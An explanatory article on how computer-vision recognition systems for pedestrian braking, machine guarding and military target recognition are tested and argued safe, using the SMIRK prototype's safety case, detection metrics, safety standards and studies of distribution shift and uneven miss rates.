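# Validating computer vision for safety-critical recognition and targeting

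## What a recognition system does and what its test score measures

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a scene contains, where they are and how they move. Carmakers use recognition systems based on it to make a car brake for a pedestrian, factories and building sites use them to stop a machine when a worker comes too close, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles, weapons and people in sensor data. Most current systems use neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions of numerical parameters until the output fits a large set of example images. Nobody can work out from the parameters alone how a network will respond to a new scene, so confidence in it has to come largely from testing.

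Developers usually start by measuring held-out accuracy, which is the system's performance on images held back from training but taken from the same collection. People who plan to rely on the system in traffic, in a factory or in war need to know how it will behave in scenes the developers didn't choose. How much held-out accuracy helps them depends on what the system does with each image and what the score counts.

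### From sensor to action

SMIRK, a research prototype for emergency braking, is a convenient example because its developers published the code, the data and a full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the work. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

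SMIRK takes input from a radar and a forward-facing camera that supplies ten frames a second. When the radar picks up an object, software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera frame goes to a detector, a model that locates objects of given classes in an image. SMIRK's detector has a single class, "pedestrian". For each candidate, it returns a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a score between 0 and 1. The score ranks candidates by strength but is not necessarily the probability that a person is there. SMIRK uses a threshold of 0.448 to turn the score into a yes or no.

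When the detector reports a pedestrian, SMIRK runs two more checks before braking. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both, the car brakes at full power. The second network serves as a runtime monitor, a component that watches inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response when they look unreliable. But the monitor can also cause SMIRK to miss a pedestrian the detector had found, because an object it wrongly rejects once stays rejected in every later frame.

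An encounter, meaning one meeting between the system and a person or object, usually covers many video frames. At 70 km/h, the highest speed for which the team designed SMIRK, a car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, while the camera takes 40 frames. Many systems therefore link boxes across frames into a track and act only when detections in several frames agree. For the person on the road, the outcome of the whole encounter matters more than the result in any one frame. The SMIRK team accordingly required that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame.

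A system that guards machinery works in much the same way, and its final step is to slow the machine or cut its power. Bruce Schachter describes the usual design for military target recognition in *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Automatic target recognition*. A first stage flags anything unusual in the image. A classifier then rejects clutter and assigns what remains to predefined categories. The system reports the results, often as an overlay on an operator's display. Schachter regards most such systems as aids to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated.

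### Counting hits and errors

To score a detector, people first draw boxes around the objects in the test images. Software then compares the detector's boxes with theirs by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, a common pass mark. At a given pass mark, recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real.

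If a detector finds 470 of the 500 pedestrians in a test set and adds 20 false boxes, its recall is 470/500, or 94%, and its precision is 470/490, or about 96%.

Both figures depend on the conventions used to calculate them. The SMIRK team shows two boxes around real pedestrians that scored 0.3 and 0.4 and so counted as false, although braking would have been right in both cases. In one case, a stray pixel of the person had probably made the reference box too large. The labels need scrutiny too, because what testers call truth is, according to Schachter's chapter, more realistically expert opinion. The database may also exempt the detector from finding objects that are out of range, mostly hidden or half outside the frame. Recall then covers only the objects that somebody judged it fair to require, so it depends on the rule for exempting the others.

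An image contains no definite number of places where a detector could correctly report nothing, so true negatives have no clear meaning in detection, as the review *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) also notes. Engineers instead count false alarms per image, per hour or per square kilometre. The choice of unit can greatly change the count. Schachter points out that one rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms a second, or a single one if the testers count rocks. SMIRK's limit is one false box per thousand images. At ten frames a second, that would allow one every 100 seconds if the detector ran continuously, which is one reason to run it only when the radar detects an object on a collision course.

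### The threshold and who bears the errors

Lowering the threshold finds more people and produces more false boxes. Suppose a lower setting finds 485 of the same 500 pedestrians and produces 150 false boxes. Recall rises to 97% and precision drops to 76%. A higher setting that finds 430 with four false boxes has 86% recall and 99% precision. Schachter gives the extreme case of a system that reports a target at every pixel, which detects 100% of targets and is useless. Readers can therefore learn very little from recall reported without the accompanying false alarms.

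Researchers who compare detectors often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average precision. The standard version comes from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, and *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out the computation:

1. Match each predicted box to at most one labelled object at a given IoU pass mark.
2. Sweep the threshold and record precision and recall at each setting.
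3. At each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, take the best precision available at that recall or higher, and average the 101 values.
4. Repeat for ten pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95, and average again.
5. Average over the categories.

The overall score combines so many averages that it hides large differences in performance. *GTR* (2026), which introduces a fast detector, reports an overall score of 58.9 for the large version. The same model scores 76.8 when a box only has to reach an IoU of 0.50, 42.4 on small objects and 76.0 on large ones. Rankings can also change with the measure used. In the same comparison tables, the rival detector D-FINE-X beats RF-DETR-X overall by 59.3 to 58.6 but trails it at the 0.50 pass mark by 76.8 to 77.4.

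COCO counts an object as "small" if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. Early braking depends on detecting objects of this size, since an adult 80 metres away is about 20 pixels tall by the dimensions of SMIRK's camera. Average precision also gives a child ahead of the car no more weight than a parked van beside it. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) criticises the measure more generally for ignoring the driver's viewpoint and the particular demands of driving. An installed system runs at one threshold, and average precision does not show the miss rate or false-alarm rate that people will experience at that setting.

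Somebody has to pick the setting, and the choice distributes harm differently in each use.

| Use | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian braking | The car may hit the pedestrian | Sudden braking endangers the occupants and the traffic behind |
| Stopping machinery | The machine may strike or crush a worker | Work stops; an abrupt halt may shed a load, and repeated ones tempt crews to switch the guard off |
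| Military target recognition | An enemy weapon stays in action against the attacker's forces or the people they defend | A civilian, a wounded soldier or a civilian object may come under attack |

The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than needless braking, but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also kill, and the team judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier study of the same prototype, identifies a rear-end collision as the likely result. The team therefore set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false boxes within their limit on 27,843 images, and separately required the detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver. In a car without one, nobody could be relied on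 to brake after a miss, so the same threshold would need a new justification.

On a road or a factory floor, detecting a person triggers a protective response, so a low threshold is the cautious choice. When a military system looks for targets to attack, a detection puts whoever is in the box at risk, so a high threshold is safer for civilians. The scoring rules can also hide the most important error. Schachter asks whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck should count as correct or as a false alarm, and leaves the answer to each project. One option is a "don't care" class, whose detections don't affect the score, but a system could then repeatedly report civilian trucks as targets without lowering its measured precision.

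### Why a held-out score is informative

Developers divide their images into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings such as the threshold, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Every choice they make by looking at a set of images fits the system a little to the quirks of those images, so a score on the same images overstates how well the system performs on new ones.

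Video data can easily leak between training and test sets because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The SMIRK team kept all frames of a sequence in the same part of the dataset and used different simulated people in different parts. The final test set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker who did not appear in the training data. Engineers who had not helped build the model led the final test.

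Careful splitting makes a test score a fair measure of performance on one population of scenes. Using that score to predict future performance requires assuming that the test scenes and the scenes in use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of scene appears with the same frequency and looks the same in both. Under that assumption, the test is a random sample of future scenes, and its average score approaches the average in use as the sample grows. Without it, there is no such statistical guarantee. Schachter makes the same point about measured detection probability, which predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resembles the data already processed. Differences between the two distributions, known as distribution shift, are common enough in practice that the assumption needs its own evidence.

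The 500 pedestrians show what is at stake. Suppose that 400 of them appear by day and 100 at night, and that all 30 misses fall at night. Recall is then 100% by day and 70% at night, and the headline figure is a weighted average:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%

The same detector will find 85% of pedestrians if half of all encounters in use happen at night, and 70% on a route driven only after dark. The 94% score therefore depends on both the detector and the mix of scenes in the test. Even this correction assumes that night scenes in use resemble those in the test, with the same street lighting, rain and clothing.

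The remedy at this stage is to report results for each condition separately. The SMIRK team did this for eight groups, including women, children, and pedestrians who were distant, running or partly visible. No group covers night because SMIRK's operating conditions include only clear daylight. Operating conditions are the places, weather, light, speeds and kinds of scene for which a safety claim is made.

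A count of boxes can also mislead when the test images come from video, because one person can account for many boxes. For example, 100 night-time pedestrians might be ten people in ten frames each. If the detector misses 30 of those boxes, its recall per frame is 70% whether it lost many of the people for a tenth of a second, which tracking would repair, or never found three of them.

### Verification and validation

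Engineers distinguish two questions that a test may answer. Verification asks whether the builders made the system to its specification. Validation asks whether the system serves its intended use. (The "validation set" of machine learning is a tool for choosing settings and has little to do with this sense of the word.)

SMIRK's specification covers a rural road with at most one pedestrian, upright and in clear daylight. A detector that misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres passes verification on that requirement. Validation has to establish whether a 7% miss rate is tolerable and whether the specification can acceptably leave out a person lying on the road. No score on the specified images can settle either question. Even a perfect detector would be useless if the trigger came too late. The team did some validation of this by checking the four-second trigger against braking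 distances at different speeds.

Validation also has to cover the action that follows a detection, because braking or steering changes what the camera records next. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared driving models' errors on recorded data with how the same models drove in a simulator, and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had reported. The paper gives three reasons. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it can hide failures in the rare dangerous moments. The usual error measure can give a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right the same score when only one of them hits a car. Small errors also compound in live driving, because each one moves the vehicle to a position that isn't in the recording. The models studied steer the car rather than only detecting objects, and the real-world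 tests used a small radio-controlled vehicle, so the size of the gap may be different for a braking system. The same three problems plausibly still apply, which is a reason not to treat a detector's score as a forecast of collisions avoided.

Schachter makes a similar distinction for military trials. A test is internally valid if it is fair and free of extraneous factors, and externally valid if its results generalise to operations. His examples of what spoils external validity include an enemy who changes tactics, aircraft vibration and dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor.

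## Stating a safety claim and building the argument for it

Nobody can check whether a test result applies in operation unless the safety claim specifies the operating conditions. The claim "the detector is accurate" doesn't specify those conditions, which errors count, or how many are too many. Safety engineers first describe the operating conditions, then work out what could go wrong in them, and then state what the whole system must do about it. They decide what the vision component has to deliver only after completing these steps.

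### From a stretch of road to a requirement

The SMIRK team added further restrictions to the rural road, single pedestrian and clear daylight already described. The road is single-lane asphalt with clear markings and no other traffic. The pedestrian stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h, and the sensors are clean. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* explains that the team chose ideal conditions so that it could finish a complete safety case. The safety claim covers only these conditions. If the pedestrian hesitates halfway across, or a second one follows, the car is outside them and good test results are no longer evidence of how it will behave.

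All the participating organisations then held a hazard analysis workshop to consider how the system could cause harm. They identified the two hazards described earlier, missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly. The team used these to write one requirement for the whole system, that SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians and the "only if" covers needless braking. The team then required the vision component to identify pedestrians once the four-second trigger fires and to reject objects unlike the training data.

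The team set figures only after that. Besides meeting the limits on misses and false boxes already described, the component must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, place them within 50 cm of their true position and process ten images a second. The team took the 93% from a worked example in published guidance and checked in trials that it was workable. It adapted other requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection. It did not derive the figures from a rate of injury that road users would tolerate. This weakens the safety argument, because reaching 93% does not show that the component is safe enough.

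### Weighting errors by consequence

SMIRK's requirements don't treat all misses alike. The explicit limit on misses applies within 50 metres, where the car has least room to stop. The four-second rule also accounts for speed. A pedestrian 60 metres ahead of a car doing 70 km/h is about three seconds away, while a person standing ten metres from a stationary car is in no danger from it.

The five-frame rule deals with persistent misses, which are much more likely to lead to a collision than isolated ones. If a detector misses pedestrians in 7% of frames at random, it will miss the same person in five consecutive frames about twice in a million sequences, since 0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017. Another detector with the same 7% rate might miss one pedestrian in fourteen in every frame, so that about 7% of sequences consist entirely of misses.

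Errors of position also differ in their consequences. If a predicted box places a truck a metre too far away, the car may brake late, whereas a box a metre too near makes it brake early. Intersection over union can give both boxes the same score. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that distinguishes them. For each detected object, it multiplies two quantities: the share of the object's outline, seen from the car, that the predicted box covers, and a comparison of true and predicted distances that falls below 1 when the box is too far away. A box that is too large or too near is not penalised. The paper averages this score with a standard one that also counts missed objects and false boxes.

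In an earlier simulation study, the same group compared several measures with the rate at which simulated cars collided. The combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, compared with 0.699 for average precision. In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues applied the measures to nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Some detectors that did well on standard scores, including the camera-based PGD and the fusion system BEVFusion, did less well on the safety-oriented one.

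For training, the group uses a graded version of intersection over union that gives each point of the real object a weight:

weight = (distance from car to object's centre / distance from car to point)^α

For a car four metres long whose centre is ten metres ahead, α = 2 gives the near end a weight of 1.56 and the far end 0.69. Further training with this measure modestly raised the combined scores of two camera-based detectors, one from 64.2 to 65.4 and the other from 64.1 to 64.8.

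The weighting made a larger difference when the group evaluated cars that receive data from roadside sensors. With laser scanners, the roadside data raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 under ordinary overlap, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 under weighted overlap. The system with roadside data found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

These results support choosing detectors by more than average precision, but they do not show that the new score measures safety. The group that designed the score also ran the comparison with collisions, using simulation. The weights depend only on distance, and Liao and colleagues leave time to collision to future work. Because the score tolerates boxes that are too near, it is also a poor measure of needless braking, which SMIRK's hazard analysis rated as potentially fatal.

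### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

A safety case connects requirements like these to the evidence for them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. SMIRK's top claim is that the vision component satisfies its safety requirements within the operating conditions. The SMIRK team breaks this down into smaller claims until a document supports each one. For example, it claims that the test data are sufficient and that the testers were independent of the developers.

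A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. For a claim about all pedestrians, one defeater would be that the test images contain no one in work clothes. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which developers write defeaters into the case and must answer each one or openly accept it as remaining risk.

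Several frameworks specify what such a case should contain. Carmakers already had ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as built but whose perception or specification falls short, such as a detector that overlooks a person in a dark coat. Engineers first verify the system in known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks.

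AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, covers the learned component itself. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and together they call for 34 documents. It assumes that engineers have already assigned the right safety requirements to the component, so it does not protect against a mistake at that step. Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS concentrates on development and gives less attention to systems that change in use.

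ISO/PAS 8800, issued in 2024, extends the vehicle standards to AI throughout its life cycle. It covers hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring on the road. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is for products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, lists the topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment. Developers must also track indicators during operation that would show when an assumption in the case no longer holds. Like the other frameworks, UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate and leaves developers to justify their own figures.

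### SMIRK's evidence under scrutiny

The independent testers ran the detector on 208,884 simulated images, with and without the monitor that rejects unfamiliar objects.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
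| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector meets the limit on false boxes only with the monitor, but the monitor also rejects detections of real people. Within 50 metres, the monitor raises the number of misses from 165 to 2,927. The team reported that all requirements were met, but it checked the five-frame rule against a limit of 3%. The rule as written requires success in 99% of sequences, which the component with its monitor does not achieve.

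The average also hides differences between pedestrians. Over all distances, the monitor raised misses of the businesswoman from 74 to 87 and of the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. Subtracting the other figures' misses from the total leaves at least 2,591 for him within 50 metres. The team generated the same scenarios for each figure, so he should appear in roughly 29,000 images at that range. His miss rate is therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit that the component meets on average. A separate requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The safety case nevertheless names children as the most troublesome group.

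The team also tested the complete braking system. The test variables, such as walking angle and car speed, allow 2,430 combinations, from which the team chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of settings. SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was approaching at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Both collisions counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in 13 further scenarios. So few runs can expose design faults but cannot show that failures are rare.

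All of this evidence comes from one simulator, which contains only scripted objects. The detector was therefore exposed to hardly any of the signs, bushes and animals that a real camera records, and every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature. The team expects the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but says the work on data and deployment would change most.

### Can a safety case rationalise a decision?

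Critics suspect that developers decide to release a system and then assemble an argument for it. Chen and colleagues report that developers do sometimes use the standard diagrams to document decisions they have already made. The diagrams show how an argument fits together but give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

SMIRK had more scrutiny than many systems get. Besides the independent testing, reviewers from all the partner organisations held two formal inspections, which covered the requirements and the data specification but not the test results. Three co-authors from the two organisations that had developed the model decided that the system tests had passed. Industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

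Defenders of the method respond to criticism by proposing independent review and an explicit search for counterarguments, known as defeaters. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check that each case is complete, verify that the evidence is authentic and assess whether the safeguards still work. A register would preserve the approved versions. Assurance 2.0 adds a duty to search for defeaters, which should make a one-sided case easier to spot. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, concede that the method still handles defeaters and confirmation bias poorly in practice.

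SMIRK's safety case did not prevent the looser limit or the high miss rate for the construction worker from passing as success. However, the team published its requirements next to detailed results, and only this lets outsiders find both problems. Independent review is therefore most useful when reviewers can see results for each group and run their own tests. They also need to repeat the review after every update, because evidence about one trained version may not hold for the next.

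### Driving models without a separate detector

Deriving a recall figure from a system requirement assumes that some component reports pedestrians. End-to-end driving models instead learn to go directly from sensor data to a planned route or a steering command. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that they are displacing modular software as the industry's main approach. Some have no separate perception step, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes, while others learn object detection as a side task.

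Testers can't count hits and misses if a model has no detection output. A side task produces bounding boxes, but the part of the model that plans the route may rely on other information inside the network, so a correct box around a pedestrian doesn't prove that the plan takes the pedestrian into account.

Liao and colleagues found some connection between the two in SparseDrive, an end-to-end model with a detection task. When they added their distance-weighted measure to its training, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by that score would have kept the version with more collisions. The test compared planned routes with recorded traffic, in which other road users could not react to the car.

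Alternatively, the requirement can apply to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. *Safe2Drive* (2026) offers 100 simulated scenarios for this purpose: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians crossing unexpectedly and 15 with vulnerable road users hidden from view. Testers count collisions and red-light violations, which are closer to what people care about than recall. But developers cannot tell from a collision alone whether the model missed the pedestrian or recognised one and chose badly, and they need to know this to fix the model.

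*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case of this kind for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator and accepts spoken-style instructions. The goals include rejecting dangerous instructions and carrying out safe ones in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. The goal for recognition is that SimLingo process camera information "properly". This goal doesn't specify a distance, a miss rate or a list of objects, so no test could refute it, and it gives much less protection than SMIRK's requirements.

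Other proposals set requirements for how developers build the model. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends hazard analysis to training. Its hazards include a perception module that learns too little about small debris on motorways and training that rewards fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. Chen and colleagues organise the safety case by phase of development and then by factors such as people, methods and measurement. Both approaches can uncover a cause of failure before anyone drives the car, but the finished model still needs testing because a careful process can still produce a model that fails to detect people.

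Developers can also add a separate safeguard that can overrule the model. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes one that checks the final driving command and reports up to 53% fewer critical collisions in rare simulated situations. The safeguard works only with models that expose what they have detected in the scene. The recognition requirement therefore still applies, because the safeguard can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from those detections.

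*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence so far consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) recommends modular or hybrid designs wherever the law requires traceable decisions or formal safety certification. That advice may not last, since *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current methods of assuring one module at a time will reach their limits in fully autonomous vehicles.

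## Why performance changes on new scenes

Testers can check a requirement such as detecting 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres only on the images they have. Recall may fall by a few points or collapse in another city, on a wet evening or with a different camera. Engineers need to know the cause, because more varied training images fix some of these losses and do little for others.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define difficult driving scenes by what the training data cover rather than by what people find hard. A scene is a "corner case" if its combination of image and label has almost no probability under the training data. In a covariate case, such as fog, the whole image looks unlike the training images although everything in it is familiar. In a semantic case, such as an unknown animal on an ordinary street,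 the image as a whole looks familiar but one region doesn't. With P for the distribution of the training data:

covariate: P(image) ≈ 0 and P(label) > 0

semantic: P(image) > 0, but P(region) ≈ 0 and P(label) ≈ 0

The same scene can therefore be a corner case for one detector and routine for another. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier catalogue lists traffic jams as anomalies, although the self-driving systems that BMW and Daimler sold at the time worked only in jams. Their definition does not cover a child hidden behind a parked van, because the image may look ordinary until the child steps out. It also leaves out a change in the mix of familiar scenes, such as more driving at night.

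### Rebuilding a test set

Scores can fall on new images even when researchers try to collect them in the same way as the old ones. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years researchers compared image classifiers, which assign a category to a whole picture, on the same held-out part of it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to make a new test set of 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform and gave them the original instructions.

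Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points on the new images, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations: chance in drawing the new images, years of tuning to the old test set, and a real difference between the two collections. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way. If tuning were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

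The remaining explanation was a difference between the collections. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original levels. A slight difference in how people selected images had lowered accuracy by more than ten points, even though the new set was designed to match the original. A detector's test score therefore needs a record of how people chose the images as well as how many there were.

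### New places and sensors

Detectors for driving can perform far worse in a country they weren't trained in. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around cars using data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They trained one on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daylight, and tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. Its average precision on the easiest group of cars was 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the same design trained on the Waymo data.

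The detector trained in Germany could still find American cars, but it misjudged their size. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the model has to infer the rest from its training data, and German cars are smaller. When Wang and colleagues kept the position of each predicted box but corrected its size, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. Detectors trained elsewhere also found about as many German cars as the German-trained one, once the required overlap between predicted and true boxes was low enough. Such an error might matter little to a braking system that uses only the near face of the car ahead, but a system that plans overtaking also needs the position of the far end.

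Because the team knew the cause, they could fix the problem with little work. They rescaled the cars in the German training scenes to the average American size and trained the detector further, which brought the score to 53.3. Further training on ten labelled American scenes brought it to 70.9. The study covers only cars, so it provides no evidence that correcting for size would help as much with pedestrians.

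The sensor also affects performance, independently of the location. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam lidar, and each car in it returns about a tenth as many laser points as in the Waymo data. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on nuScenes itself when judged on boxes seen from above, but 78.8 on Waymo and 89.0 on another American dataset, because better sensors more than made up for the unfamiliar streets.

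Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, did the same kind of swap between datasets, using pedestrians filmed with ordinary cameras. The Caltech dataset comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles, and CityPersons covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false box per image.

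| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons | Trained and tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 43.7 | 11.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 36.5 | 11.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 40.8 | 16.4 |

BGCNet and CSP are pedestrian detectors, while the other two are general object detectors. On Caltech, BGCNet missed fewer than half as many people as Faster R-CNN, but on CityPersons it missed slightly more. Hasan and colleagues attribute this change to design choices fitted to the benchmarks, such as fixed proportions for a pedestrian's box, and to limited training data. Caltech contains only 1,273 different people. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), a follow-up, also found that general detectors usually transfer better.

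Training on varied images helped more than training on images close to the test set. The group trained Cascade R-CNN on a large mixture of street and surveillance images, then on driving scenes from 12 European countries. The detector's miss rate on Caltech was 2.5%, compared with 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. Training on web and surveillance images alone was not enough for the harder CityPersons set, where the miss rate was 15% to 16%.

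### Weather, light and damaged images

Rain, fog and darkness remove some of the detail that distinguishes a person from the background. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) also identifies problems from changes in viewpoint and perspective, and from damaged sensors, which can produce blurred, noisy or pixelated images. A network that has learned to rely on fine detail has little information left to use when that detail is lost.

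Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 to measure how changes in image quality affect classifiers. They applied artificial corruptions, such as simulated snow and motion blur, to the existing ImageNet test images at increasing strength. The objects and labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the change in the image. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the strongest corruptions. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% on clean images to 60.7% with altered brightness, 19.7% with pixelation and 10.0% with motion blur. An average over all corruptions would hide these differences.

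Artificial corruption is a convenient way to approximate bad weather, and real recordings of bad weather are scarce. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled 8,311 street images from widely used collections. Among the 5,933 with labelled pedestrians, they found 277 rainy scenes and hardly any with fog or snow. There were enough night scenes to compare with daytime ones, and eight pedestrian detectors missed an average of 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night.

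### Cues from the background

A network learns whatever helps it predict the labels, including features that often appear alongside the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. Held-out photographs from the same clinics would contain the ink too, so the shortcut would raise the test score but wouldn't help diagnose a patient no surgeon has examined yet.

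The same could happen on a road. Suppose 95% of the pedestrians in a collection stand on a pavement or crossing, and a detector finds 98% of those but only 40% of people in the middle of the road. Its overall recall is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 95%, even though it misses most of the people in front of the car. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures and backgrounds among the shortcuts that researchers have found in image models, which likewise had high average accuracy but poor accuracy for particular groups.

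Testers can look for a shortcut by using images that show the object without what usually appears with it, but they need enough of these images. Two pictures of people in the carriageway, for example, would be too few for choosing a braking system. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that had learned shortcuts. In all but one of its datasets, each rare combination had only two validation examples, so a model could get both right by luck and be selected. The corrected models' validation scores significantly overestimated their results on the test data.

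### Hidden people and unusual arrangements

For ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, workers recruited online photographed everyday objects in places and positions that web photographs seldom show. People rarely have trouble with such pictures, but ResNet-50 recognised the objects in 25.9% of them, compared with 75.9% on ImageNet. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, but that can hardly explain a gap of 50 points.

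For pedestrians, the best-measured difficulty of this kind is occlusion, where something hides part of the body. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate of 6.2% on Caltech applies to people who are at least 65% visible. For people between 20% and 65% visible, Hasan and colleagues measured 55.3%. Training can't restore the information lost when limbs are hidden, but a shortage of examples also contributes, since the same detector's miss rate for these people fell to 31.0% with the more varied training described above. More data might reduce it further, but probably not to zero.

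A conventional detector has a fixed list of classes, so it can only miss an unfamiliar object or mislabel it. Runtime monitors are meant to detect such inputs during use.

### Who the detector misses

Li and colleagues looked at whether the burden of misses falls evenly. Two annotators labelled pedestrians by apparent sex and age, with a third person settling disagreements, and the team took skin-tone labels from an existing American collection. It then ran eight published detectors. Their average miss rates, in per cent, were:

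| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Lighter skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

Across day and night combined, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight did worse on children, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Its gap was smaller in percentage points than that of some other detectors, but it still missed children about five times as often as adults.

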